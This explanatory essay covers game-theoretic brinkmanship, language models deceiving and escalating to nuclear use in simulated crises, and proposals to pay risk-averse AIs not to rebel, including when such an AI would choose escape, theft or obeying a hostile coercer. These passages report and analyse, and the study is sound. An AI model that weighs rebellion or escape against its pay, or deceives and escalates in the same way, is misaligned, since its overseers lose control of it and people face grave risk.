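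Caution has the opposite effect in Osborne's war of attrition, even though opponents there also concede faster to a cautious side. In this model, if an opponent is expected to concede quickly and doesn't, it soon looks as if it never will.

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the model in the laboratory by adding obstinate computer players. As the theory predicts, human subjects copied the computers' demands, though some instead opened with demands low enough to satisfy an obstinate opponent. Subjects also made aggressive demands more often than they should have, and their standoffs lasted longer than predicted. This suggests that people who imitate obstinate bargainers waste more of what they are bargaining over than rational imitators would.

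### Does a reputation for madness help leaders?

The evidence from international politics is less favorable to madmen than Ellsberg's logic might suggest. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), Roseanne McManus statistically compared leaders with and without a reputation for madness. Such a reputation made it harder for leaders to deter challenges in general. In crises it sometimes hurt them too, but it could help under certain conditions.

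McManus's earlier article, *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), suggests what those conditions might be. It distinguishes leaders who calculate rationally but have extreme preferences from leaders who don't weigh consequences at all, and madness about a single issue from madness about everything. Using the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, McManus argues that a leader gains most by seeming to hold extreme preferences about one issue. An opponent can satisfy such a leader by conceding on that issue, but has much less reason to concede to a leader who seems dangerous in every situation.

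In *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020), a review of the historical record, Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge find that madman behavior usually fails, because the target misses the message, doesn't believe it, or doubts that the madman would keep any promise of restraint.

The port dispute illustrates that last problem. Suppose the defender thinks a mad attacker would start a war one time in ten even after receiving the port. Giving in is then worth −10 instead of 0, so the defender will refuse unless the risk of war from refusing exceeds 18 percent, twice the usual limit. Seeming mad raises the defender's estimate of that risk, but it also reduces what the defender gains by complying.

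Joshua Schwartz found somewhat more support for the theory in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), which reports five survey experiments. Being seen as mad gave leaders a limited advantage against foreign adversaries, but it also significantly hurt their standing with their own public, which could undo the advantage.

McManus's comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a reputation for madness from the effect of the disputes themselves, because leaders who seem mad may get into harder disputes than others. Schwartz assigned madness at random, but only in hypothetical scenarios. Together, the studies suggest that looking slightly unhinged about one thing can help in a crisis, but that a general reputation for madness is probably a liability.

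### Automated threats

A leader who cannot seem mad could hand the launch decision to a machine. Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025), using preregistered survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was making nuclear threats. In some versions, the threat relied on an automated launch system that reduced human control over whether Russia would use its weapons.

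The results supported Schelling's logic. Participants could find an automated threat more credible than one that left the decision to people, and could be more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a warning, since automating the threat also raises the risk of nuclear war.

In a real crisis, persuading the target would be harder. The participants learned about the automation from the scenario, but a government would have to show its enemy that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off. An enemy can't see this in software as plainly as a driver can see a steering wheel lying in the road. The Soviet Union did build a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter, in the 1980s, but kept it largely secret, much as in *Dr. Strangelove*. Like a reputation for madness, automation also makes it harder to credibly promise safety to a target that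 complies. If a launch system might fire by mistake, complying doesn't make the target safe, and the target may prefer to destroy the system.

### What a cautious agent can use

A cautious agent does best with commitments that work whatever its opponent thinks of its character. A garrison with no ships to retreat in, or a delegate with no authority to concede, would be just as effective if everyone knew that the agent was terrified of war. But the opponent knows how much such an agent would want a way out and will suspect a hidden one, so the agent should let the opponent inspect the arrangement.

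Pretending to be irrational is the least promising tactic for an agent that is publicly known to be cautious. In Abreu and Gul's model, a player known not to be obstinate can't pass as obstinate, and gives in at once to an opponent who might be. The agent could still bluff if its opponent knew little about it, or if it had a record of stubbornness in similar disputes.

Extreme caution can also prevent an agent from making commitments that would have worked. An agent following maximin would never bind itself if there were any chance that its opponent had already done so. The opponent could exploit this by leaving slight doubt about whether it had committed.

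Some of Schelling's defenses remove the incentive to make a threat. A secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, which gave the pirates less reason to demand it. Such measures suit a cautious agent if they are in place and well known before anyone makes a threat. A general commitment never to give in also aims to deter threats, but it is much riskier if an opponent tests it.

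If the opponent regrets a commitment, the agent can help it find an interpretation that permits a retreat. This requires no boldness. For example, two sides that have promised their publics "proportionate contributions" may discover that the phrase has several meanings. Schelling advised that whoever offers such an excuse should not treat the resulting concession as a victory, since the opponent will not concede if doing so looks like a defeat.

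## Brinkmanship: threats that raise the risk of shared disaster

A commitment such as burning a bridge works by making a response certain. When the response would ruin both sides, few leaders want to make it certain, and opponents doubt those who say they have. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of ruin instead, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener starts something that may get out of hand, such as a naval blockade or a military alert, and the opponent can end the danger by giving in.

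### Why a risk is easier to believe than a certainty

Schelling pictured two climbers tied together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can frighten the other by threatening to jump, because the jump would kill them both. But if the ground is loose and the wind is gusting, a climber who steps closer to the edge raises the risk that both will fall, even if he doesn't intend to. The other climber may then concede to get them both back from the edge.

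Slantchev retells another of Schelling's examples, a chess game with an added outcome, called disaster, that is worse for both players than losing. Disaster happens as soon as one player's knight and the other player's queen have both crossed the middle of the board. Rational players never let this happen. The player who crosses first keeps the other's piece out, because the second player could cross only by choosing disaster.

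In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling changed the rule so that when both pieces are across, a referee rolls a die and disaster happens only on a one. If both are still across after the next move, the referee rolls again. Crossing second now carries a risk of about 17 percent, so a player can do it to put pressure on the first without making disaster certain.

The new rule also shifts the advantage from whoever crossed first to whoever can better tolerate the roll of the die. With the payoffs of the port dispute, the attacker would accept a 17 percent risk and the defender would withdraw its piece.

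A smaller threat is also safer for the side that makes it, because the opponent may refuse to comply, or the disaster may happen by mistake even if the opponent complies. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, conclude that a threatener should use the smallest threat that works. A government cannot be confident that a limited nuclear war will stay limited, but it can reduce the threat by taking a step that has only a small chance of starting a large war.

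### The highest risk a side will run

The calculation for the port dispute works for a disaster of any size. If winning is worth 10, conceding is worth 0 and a disaster would cost *D*, refusing to concede is worth

10(1 − *p*) − *Dp*,

where *p* is the risk of disaster. This is more than 0 as long as

*p* < 10/(10 + *D*).

A side that would lose 1,000 in a disaster has a limit of 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. A side that would lose 100 has a limit of about 9 percent, the same as the defender of the port. At a 5 percent risk, refusing is worth −40.5 to the first side and 4.5 to the second, so the first side concedes.

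If conceding is worth something other than 0, the limit is

(win − concede)/(win − disaster),

with each word standing for the utility of that outcome. Political scientists call this limit a side's resolve. It rises if the prize grows, if conceding becomes more painful or if the disaster becomes milder.

Brinkmanship works only if the risk is higher than the target will accept but lower than the threatener's own limit. The side that would lose 100 can use any risk between about 1 and 9 percent against the side that would lose 1,000, and it has no reason to go much above 1. The more cautious side cannot use brinkmanship in return, because it would need a risk of more than 9 percent to move its opponent and will accept no more than 1.

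The formula gives the highest risk a side would accept, because it assumes that the opponent will give in if no disaster happens. If a side that would lose 100 expects the opponent to give in only half the time when disaster is avoided, its limit falls from 9 percent to 5/105, or just under 5 percent, so a 5 percent risk would make it concede too.

The limit also applies to each decision separately, because a side that has survived one risk no longer counts it when deciding whether to run the next. A side with a 9 percent limit could therefore go through five rounds at 5 percent each if it believed each time that one more round would settle the matter. The total risk would be 23 percent, which the side would have refused at the start.

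### Alternating escalation

In the late 1980s the political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal models, beginning with *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987). Two states take turns. On its turn, a state can give in, launch an all-out attack, or escalate by raising the risk that war will start without anyone deciding on it. An all-out attack is never worthwhile because the other state could retaliate, so the choice is between giving in and escalating. If the state escalates and no war starts, the turn passes to the other side.

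Suppose the attacker has moved into the port and the defender must respond. The first escalation carries a 5 percent risk of war, the next 10 percent, the next 15 percent, and so on. Each side knows the highest risk the other will accept, which is 9 percent for the defender and 33 percent for the attacker. The defender would never take the 15 percent step, so the attacker can win by taking the 10 percent step. The defender can foresee that escalating would expose it to a 5 percent risk and then a 10 percent risk, and that it would lose the port anyway, so it concedes at once.

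With full information, the less resolute side gives in without a crisis, so a crisis requires some doubt about which side is less resolute. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), Powell modeled crises in which neither side is sure of the other's resolve, and found that the more resolute side does not always win.

A shorter game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The defender can answer the attacker's move with a step that has a 5 percent risk of war. The attacker can then back down or take a step with a 20 percent risk. If the attacker takes that step and war does not follow, the defender can back down or take a step with a 50 percent risk. If that step does not lead to war either, the attacker gives up. The defender is usually cautious and values war at −100, but it may be a hard-liner that values war at only −5. The attacker values war at −20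 and cannot tell which type of defender it faces.

Only a hard-liner would take the last step. After the defender's first step, escalating is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the attacker if the defender is cautious. If the defender is a hard-liner, escalating is worth −0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = −12. The attacker should back down if it thinks there is at least a one in four chance that the defender is a hard-liner.

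Suppose that chance is 30 percent. The attacker backs down, and the cautious defender knows this, so it takes the first step, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The defender wins even though its limit is 9 percent and the attacker's is 33 percent.

If only 10 percent of defenders are hard-liners, a cautious defender can no longer bluff every time. In equilibrium it bluffs one time in three, so one in four defenders who take the first step is a hard-liner. At that share the attacker is indifferent, and it backs down 84 percent of the time.

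A crisis is more dangerous when the defender is unsure how bold the attacker is. Suppose hard-liners are still 10 percent of defenders, but nine in ten attackers are timid, with the same payoffs as the cautious defender. A timid attacker would never take the 20 percent step, so a cautious defender gains by always bluffing. The few bold attackers know that most defenders are bluffing, so they always escalate. When a cautious defender meets a bold attacker, it runs a 24 percent risk of war, nearly three times its limit, although neither side has made a mistake.

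An attacker's doubt about whether a defender is cautious protects a cautious defender. Once the attacker is sure, the defender has to concede immediately, as it does in the game with full information.

### Many small risks

Michael Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2008), study an aggressor that demands payments from a weaker party and cannot make binding commitments. If war would hurt the aggressor too, an outright threat of war is not credible. But if the aggressor can take an action that leads to war with some small probability, it can extract a steady stream of payments.

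Suppose the attacker demands 0.5 a month from the defender of the port and answers any refusal with a provocation that has a 1 percent chance of starting a war. The defender loses 1 on average by refusing, so it does better to pay. The attacker loses only about 0.2 on average from the provocation. If letting a refusal pass would show that its threats are empty, the attacker does better to go through with the provocation, because it would otherwise lose all later payments, and even one is worth more than 0.2. By contrast, if it deliberately started the war, it would lose 20 and all later payments.

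After 20 months the defender has given up 10, the full value of the port, and the demands can continue. Caution makes this worse, because a defender that would lose 1,000 in a war would give up as much as 10 a month to avoid the same provocation.

A lump sum would not secure peace for the defender, because an attacker that already has the money can start again. Schwarz and Sonin find that continuing payments appease an aggressor more effectively, since it would lose the remaining payments by going to war. The blackmail also works only if the payments have no known end. If one payment were known to be the last, the defender could safely refuse it, because the attacker would have no later payments to protect by running a risk. The same reasoning then applies to the payment before that, and eventually to the first.

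### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On October 28, twelve days after Kennedy learned of them, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

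The blockade of Cuba was unlikely to start a war by itself, but neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev fully controlled what followed. A Soviet commander shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. General Curtis LeMay sent American bombers past their usual turning points without Kennedy's permission. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 percent. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, put it at no more than 1 percent, but later decided that senior officials had been right to put it higher.

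Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a game of chicken played over the thirteen days from October 16 to 28. Each day, either side can concede. If neither does, war breaks out with a probability that rises daily. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1. Each side's loss from disaster is between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and each side knows only its own loss. A side whose loss from disaster would be less than 1 never concedes, and each side has a one in ten chance of being this type.

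The most cautious sides concede first, so those that remain are increasingly tough. On the last day, when war is certain unless someone concedes, each side has a 16 percent chance of conceding. A side that would lose *C* in a disaster averages −0.84 if it concedes and 0.16 − 0.84*C* if it holds out, so it concedes if *C* is above 1.19. On earlier days the threshold is higher, because the risk is lower and a side that gets through the day can still concede on the next.

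| Date in October | Assumed risk of war if neither side concedes | Chance that each side concedes | Chance of war that day if the crisis has lasted until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 19 | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| 22 | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 24 | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| 26 | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| 27 | 75% | 21% | 46% |
| 28 | 100% | 16% | 71% |

Dixit and colleagues put the cumulative chance of disaster at 58 percent. They stress that their inputs are guesses informed by the history, though varying the maximum cost of disaster from 5 to 20 made little difference.

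The 58 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the concession rates in the same calculation. Both sides would still be holding out after October 19 only if each would lose less than 6.85 in a disaster. The chance of that is 0.685², or 47 percent, so about half of such crises would have ended in a concession by then. Multiplying through all thirteen days gives a total chance of disaster of about 16 percent.

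The real crisis was unusual because neither side conceded until the end. Under the assumed daily risks, a crisis that runs through October 27 without a concession has only a 4 percent chance of avoiding war until then. Either the world was very lucky or the assumed risks are too high. The order of events is more informative than these totals. The Soviet leadership decided on October 22 that it would eventually withdraw, but it first sought a better deal, and the most dangerous incidents happened during that search.

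Judging by the model, both sides were much tougher than average, or both underestimated the danger until the last two days. Khrushchev may also have started the crisis because he thought Kennedy was weak. If so, Kennedy's reputation for caution helped cause the confrontation, even though it turned out to be undeserved.

Dixit and colleagues also point out that the side making the threat must be able to remove the danger quickly once its opponent complies. LeMay still wanted to attack Cuba after Khrushchev had backed down. If the Soviets had believed that Kennedy could not restrain such officers, they would have had little reason to give in.

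### Chance or choice

Unless someone has built a doomsday machine, a nuclear war starts only when someone decides to fire. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's theory neglects this decision. Leaders may lose control of particular incidents, but they still choose how to respond to them.

Powell had recognized part of this problem. If both sides' weapons would survive a first strike and rational leaders control them, no leader would ever choose to launch an all-out attack, so only accident or irrationality could lead to one. For leaders who keep control, Powell proposed a different model in which they punish each other with limited strikes.

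Pauly and McDermott reply that ordinary human emotion supplies the missing risk, without anyone having to feign irrationality as in Nixon's madman strategy. A leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control after a humiliation, or mistake the actions of an opponent's subordinates for a deliberate provocation. Neither side can be sure what the other leader is feeling, and the more each fears an irrational choice, the more leverage the danger gives.

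Chance and choice combined closely in an incident on October 27, 1962. An American destroyer had found a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. When American planes dropped flares to take photographs, the submarine's captain thought he was under attack and ordered his crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. According to a recent account that Dixit and colleagues summarize, a signal officer got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, which delayed another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, long enough for him to see the destroyer signal an apology. Arkhipov told the captain, who canceled the order.

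The objection doesn't change the arithmetic of risk limits, because a 5 percent chance of war is just as bad whether it comes from a stray missile or an angry president. But brinkmanship is harder to practice when the risk depends on anger, because a threatener can't set the chance that someone loses their temper to just above 1 percent. More pressure may also make the target angry instead of afraid, and so more willing to run risks just when the threatener expects it to give in.

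### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action that could differ from it. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Once a model reached the nuclear options, its action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and its opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

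Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table shows each model's wins and losses against the other two.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

GPT-5.2 was the restrained player in games without a deadline. The actions it announced were usually mild, and it usually carried them out. It also issued far more conditional threats than Claude, 241 against 34 over the whole tournament, but often failed to back them up. Its rivals learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four games without a deadline. Its nuclear arsenal was larger than its opponents' in these games, but this did not help because they did not expect GPT-5.2 to use it.

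Deadlines raised the median of its highest escalation in each game from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to a level between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to strike them. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline and won six of them. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

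This change fits the formula for resolve. If conceding now means losing everything, the gap between winning and conceding grows, and so does the highest acceptable risk. GPT-5.2's rivals kept expecting it to show its earlier restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. An agent that is cautious until it is about to lose can be more dangerous than one that resists early, because its opponents have no warning of when it will stop backing down.

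Even then, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

Gemini deliberately acted unpredictably and explicitly reasoned that seeming irrational was useful. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with 72 to 75 percent for the other models, and it was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war. It won only a third of its games. Claude, which deceived more selectively, did better. It did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but usually went further than announced at the middle and upper levels of escalation.

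In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest choice was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time, so they usually failed to produce the retreat that brinkmanship is supposed to produce.

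### What the simulation can and cannot show

The rules explain part of this. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so GPT-5.2's restraint would have lost it territory even if its opponent had learned nothing about its character. A side that conceded lost even more, and the instructions for most scenarios warned that backing down would bring ruin or further challenges. It is therefore less surprising than Payne suggests that no model conceded.

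The scoring also gave little weight to shared disaster. It counted destruction as mutual only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn. In two games GPT-5.2's accidental all-out strikes annihilated Gemini's state, which in reality would probably have destroyed both countries. Models got no credit for avoiding such risks. The simulation is good evidence that opponents will exploit visible restraint, but it therefore cannot show whether restraint was a mistake.

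When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond talk of using nuclear weapons. Claude's game against itself ended in seven turns after rapid nuclear escalation. As in Rasmusen's model of toughness, two cautious players faced much less danger than two bold ones.

The sample is small, as Payne acknowledges. Three of GPT-5.2's four losses without a deadline were to Claude, so Claude's play may explain them as much as restraint does. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, including one in which defeat meant the end of the regime and another in which hesitation meant annihilation, so higher stakes could explain some of the change. Newer models have since replaced all three in the study.

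Chupilkin (2026) provides better evidence that deadlines matter in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* by changing only the deadline. Pairs of copies of the same model repeatedly chose whether to attack each other, and the first attack ended the game. An attack ended 65 percent of 80 games when the models did not know how many rounds there would be, and all 80 when they knew there would be exactly ten. Unlike in a game of chicken, the worst outcome was being attacked without attacking back. Each side therefore had a reason to strike first, and a known last round made that reason stronger, so the attacks need not have come from desperation.

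A much larger test in August 2026 had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, as advisers to real nuclear-armed states in 76 escalation scenarios. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

In Payne's games, by contrast, each model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64 to 86 percent of its games. GPT-5.2, the one model in both studies, did so in 64 percent. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave models many chances to escalate this far, but that explains only part of the gap. A 2 percent chance on each turn would add up to about 28 percent over 16 turns.

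Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the opponent and the score. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent to escalate in reply and no penalty for holding back. They also tested a form of pressure by adding sentences that called the situation a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. This raised GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use by 4 percentage points, far less than the change Payne found with deadlines.

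The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Payne played each pairing only a few times across different scenarios, so a rerun could easily change individual results. The reversal in GPT-5.2's record is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but its exact size is unreliable.

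## Whether a risk-averse AI defender can be coerced

An AI system that protects people has to be careful on their behalf, while an opponent that doesn't care about them can take more risks. How much this matters depends partly on whether the defender can use its opponent's tactics. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano started from the idea that the defender can use nearly all of those tactics.

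Suppose AI systems with goals that nobody intended control 1 percent of the world's resources, and people control the other 99 percent, split among 99 groups that are each as capable as the hostile AI. If every group can copy whatever that AI does, each should end up with as much influence as it has, and people keep 99 percent. Most ways of gaining influence are easy to copy. For example, an AI that serves people can make the same investments as a hostile one and give the profits to people. Christiano thought the assumption that people can copy the AI's strategies was not strictly true but close enough to reason from, and he listed eleven ways it might fail, three of which directly involve threats.

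### What a defender of people cannot copy

One exception is human fragility. A hostile AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and a defender may have no equivalent threat. Christiano notes that machines could instead be more fragile than people, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. But a defender whose goal is to do what people want needs those people alive and able to work out what they want. As a last resort, it could store people somewhere safe and revive them later. Christiano considers this workable but expects most people would be very unhappy with it.

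Another exception, value-sensitive bargaining, arises because the defender may have more to lose. In Christiano's example, 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. Suppose both groups value resources linearly and assign zero value to a destroyed world. By the formula for resolve, the majority would accept a risk of destruction of up to (99 − 50)/99, or 49 percent, rather than hand over half. The minority would accept a risk of up to (50 − 1)/50, or 98 percent, rather than settle for its 1 percent.

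The majority cannot use the same threat effectively against the minority. If it threatened to destroy the world unless the minority gave up its last 1 percent, it would be risking 99 to gain 1, so it would accept a risk of only 1 percent. Neither side in this example is risk-averse. If the majority also had square-root utility, the highest risk it would accept in the original dispute would fall from 49 to 29 percent. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this problem is but could imagine it being "a big deal".

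The last of the three is recklessness. Agents that don't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies, or make commitments that might end in disaster, that careful agents would avoid. Christiano thought this was a small problem because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Few people are trying to, but Christiano guessed that deliberate attempts are still the larger danger, and added that new technology could change this.

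That argument compares two ways the world might end. It barely addresses how much a reckless agent can extract from a careful one while the world survives. In the port dispute, for example, the attacker can get its way without a war.

Christiano also points out that a large coalition doesn't need to copy a minority's tactics if it can stop the minority. This is a good answer when the opponent is still gathering the means to cause a disaster. If the opponent already has them, trying to stop it may set off the disaster, and the outcome again depends on which side is willing to take the greater risk.

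### Paying an AI not to rebel

Some researchers want to make AI systems more cautious. In a proposal written for Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest that developers pay an AI a salary, which it could spend largely as it liked but would lose if it rebelled. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, which the exponential utility function in the bargaining examples describes.

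Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed half the time and otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that its developers would really pay it. With that utility function, even control of the universe is worth no more than 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of *x* dollars is worth

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)).

This is more than 0.5 if *x* is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, that offer is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would hold out for 98 percent of the universe.

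Developers would not have to get the degree of risk aversion exactly right. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would want $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for the work of a very capable system. But too much risk aversion can make an AI prefer a small, likely theft to cooperating. Suppose the AI could instead steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. With the coefficient of 0.01 above, stealing is worth only 0.09 to it. With a coefficient of 0.1, stealing is worth 0.63 and cooperating only 0.51, so it steals.

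The deal works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI would not meet this condition, and hopes that less powerful AIs could first help researchers learn how to align it.

Thornley and MacAskill designed this scheme to protect people from the AI itself. But such an AI might also have to protect people from others, and it would have the same utility function as the bargainer who got $921 out of a million dollars. If developers can influence it by paying it 10 cents a day, outsiders may be able to do the same.

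### Rival offers

Forethought argues that the risk-averse AI cares far more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If it sees a 51 percent chance that its developers will pay it $394 and at most a 50 percent chance that an outsider will pay anything, the outsider cannot win it over even by offering the whole universe. It has good reasons to trust its developers more, because they can commit publicly to paying it and build a record of doing so. An outsider might not keep its word, or its offer might be a test set by the developers.

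The same arithmetic would favor an outsider whom the AI trusted more. If the AI saw a 60 percent chance that the outsider would pay and a 51 percent chance that its developers would, the outsider could beat any offer from the developers with about $190. The developers' safety therefore depends on the AI trusting them more than any outsider. That trust would be harder to earn because the developers control almost everything the AI sees, which makes their evidence easy to doubt, and because the AI may have seen many fake offers from developers and users.

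Bribery is also easier to resist than coercion, because it works only if the AI expects the outsider to pay. A threat may work even if the AI expects nothing from the outsider except harm.

### How far trained caution extends

Whether an attacker could exploit an AI's risk aversion depends on whether the AI remains risk-averse when the stakes are enormous, but developers can safely train it only on small gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution learned on small gambles extends to astronomically large ones. The main model, Qwen3-8B, chose between a safe option, which represents cooperating with people, and riskier ones, such as a small chance of a huge payoff, which represents rebellion.

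| Training method | How often the model chose the safe option at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, including ties between options | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. But even with the best methods, the model passed up the safe option about three times in ten, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods aren't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

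Dhoot and colleagues instead trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character. They then tested the models with questions in changed formats, for example by burying the choice in a longer piece of work or replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". Their two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained with Zhang and colleagues' methods. The advantage disappeared with Google's Gemma models, and the largest Gemma model was too cautious in every test of whether it would accept a favorable gamble close to the borderline.

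In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but only weakly to the number of lives saved. A developer could therefore end up with an AI that is cautious with its own money but fairly willing to risk other people's lives. This would make the AI harder to coerce by threatening people, but few people would want a defender that takes such risks with their lives.

AI systems may become cautious without anyone intending it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty makes them more risk-averse. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8 percent drop in its appetite for risk, and the caution persisted when prompts discouraged it. An attacker whose model lacked this training would therefore tend to have a bolder model than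 the defender's, though the gap might be modest by this measure.

All three studies examined how models choose between options, not how they respond to threats. A model that turns down a bad gamble might still ignore an extortionist, or give in for reasons unrelated to its attitude to risk.

### A threat to destroy the AI's savings

One critic of the proposal imagines a hostile government threatening to destroy the AI's data centers with missiles, leaving it with nothing, unless it secretly helps the government take over the world. The government also promises that if it wins, it will protect the AI and let it keep its money. An AI that is strongly averse to losing everything seems likely to obey.

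Defenders of the proposal reply that the developers can also leave the AI with nothing, and more reliably. The developers watch the AI closely, control its salary, and have a record of keeping their word. The hostile government can see much less of what the AI does, so it may fail to punish a refusal or may punish an AI that obeyed. A missile strike is also a far more drastic step than stopping a salary, and it may fail. The threat might not come from a government at all, because developers can send fake threats to test the AI.

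Suppose the government would strike 20 percent of the time if the AI refuses and 5 percent of the time if it obeys. The developers take away the AI's money if they catch it helping the government, and wrongly do so 2 percent of the time if it stays loyal. An AI with plenty of money mainly wants to avoid losing it all. Refusing gives it a 0.80 × 0.98, or 78 percent, chance of keeping the money. If the developers catch half of all betrayals, obeying gives it a 0.95 × 0.50, or 48 percent, chance. The AI therefore refuses. The developers need to catch only about 18 percent of betrayals to keep it loyal.

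This is a strong reply to the threat as stated. It also makes the AI seem less like a contented employee, because its loyalty now depends more on the threat of losing everything than on the next payment. The critic compares the AI to a scientist whose employer holds a treasured possession hostage.

The comparison fits better the more the AI has saved. Suppose an attacker threatens to wipe out everything the AI has. The AI can give in and keep its savings, or refuse and earn another $394 unless the attacker carries out the threat. With $100 saved, it would refuse if the risk of losing everything were below 36 percent. With $500 saved, the limit falls to 0.7 percent, and with $1,000 it falls to about 1 in 22,000. The AI's attitude to a gamble of a fixed size is the same at every level of wealth, but a richer AI has more to lose when the threat is to take everything. An AI that spent its salary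 promptly, on things an attacker couldn't destroy, would be harder to coerce.

The critic also argues that such an AI would want to escape, because its developers might cut off its money by mistake or after a change of policy. Over many years, that risk could add up to more than the one-time risk of getting caught while escaping. Thornley and MacAskill's side answers that the AI cares mostly about its next $400. At $10 a day, it earns that in 40 days, and a cutoff is unlikely in so short a time. This answer is convincing for an AI that has saved little. An AI with large savings already has most of the utility it could ever get and could lose it, so its concern need not end after 40 days.

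### Threats worse than losing everything

An AI cannot lose more money than it has, which limits what an attacker can threaten. The limit disappears if the AI cares about a quantity that can go below zero. Forethought's example is an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its utility function is 1 − e^(−0.01*p*), where *p* is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones.

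With 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, the AI's utility is about −485 million. If it stands to gain at most 1 by refusing and to lose 485 million in a disaster, then by the formula for resolve it will accept a risk of only about two in a billion. An attacker could therefore coerce it by threatening to make red paperclips, even if the AI thought the threat was almost certainly a bluff.

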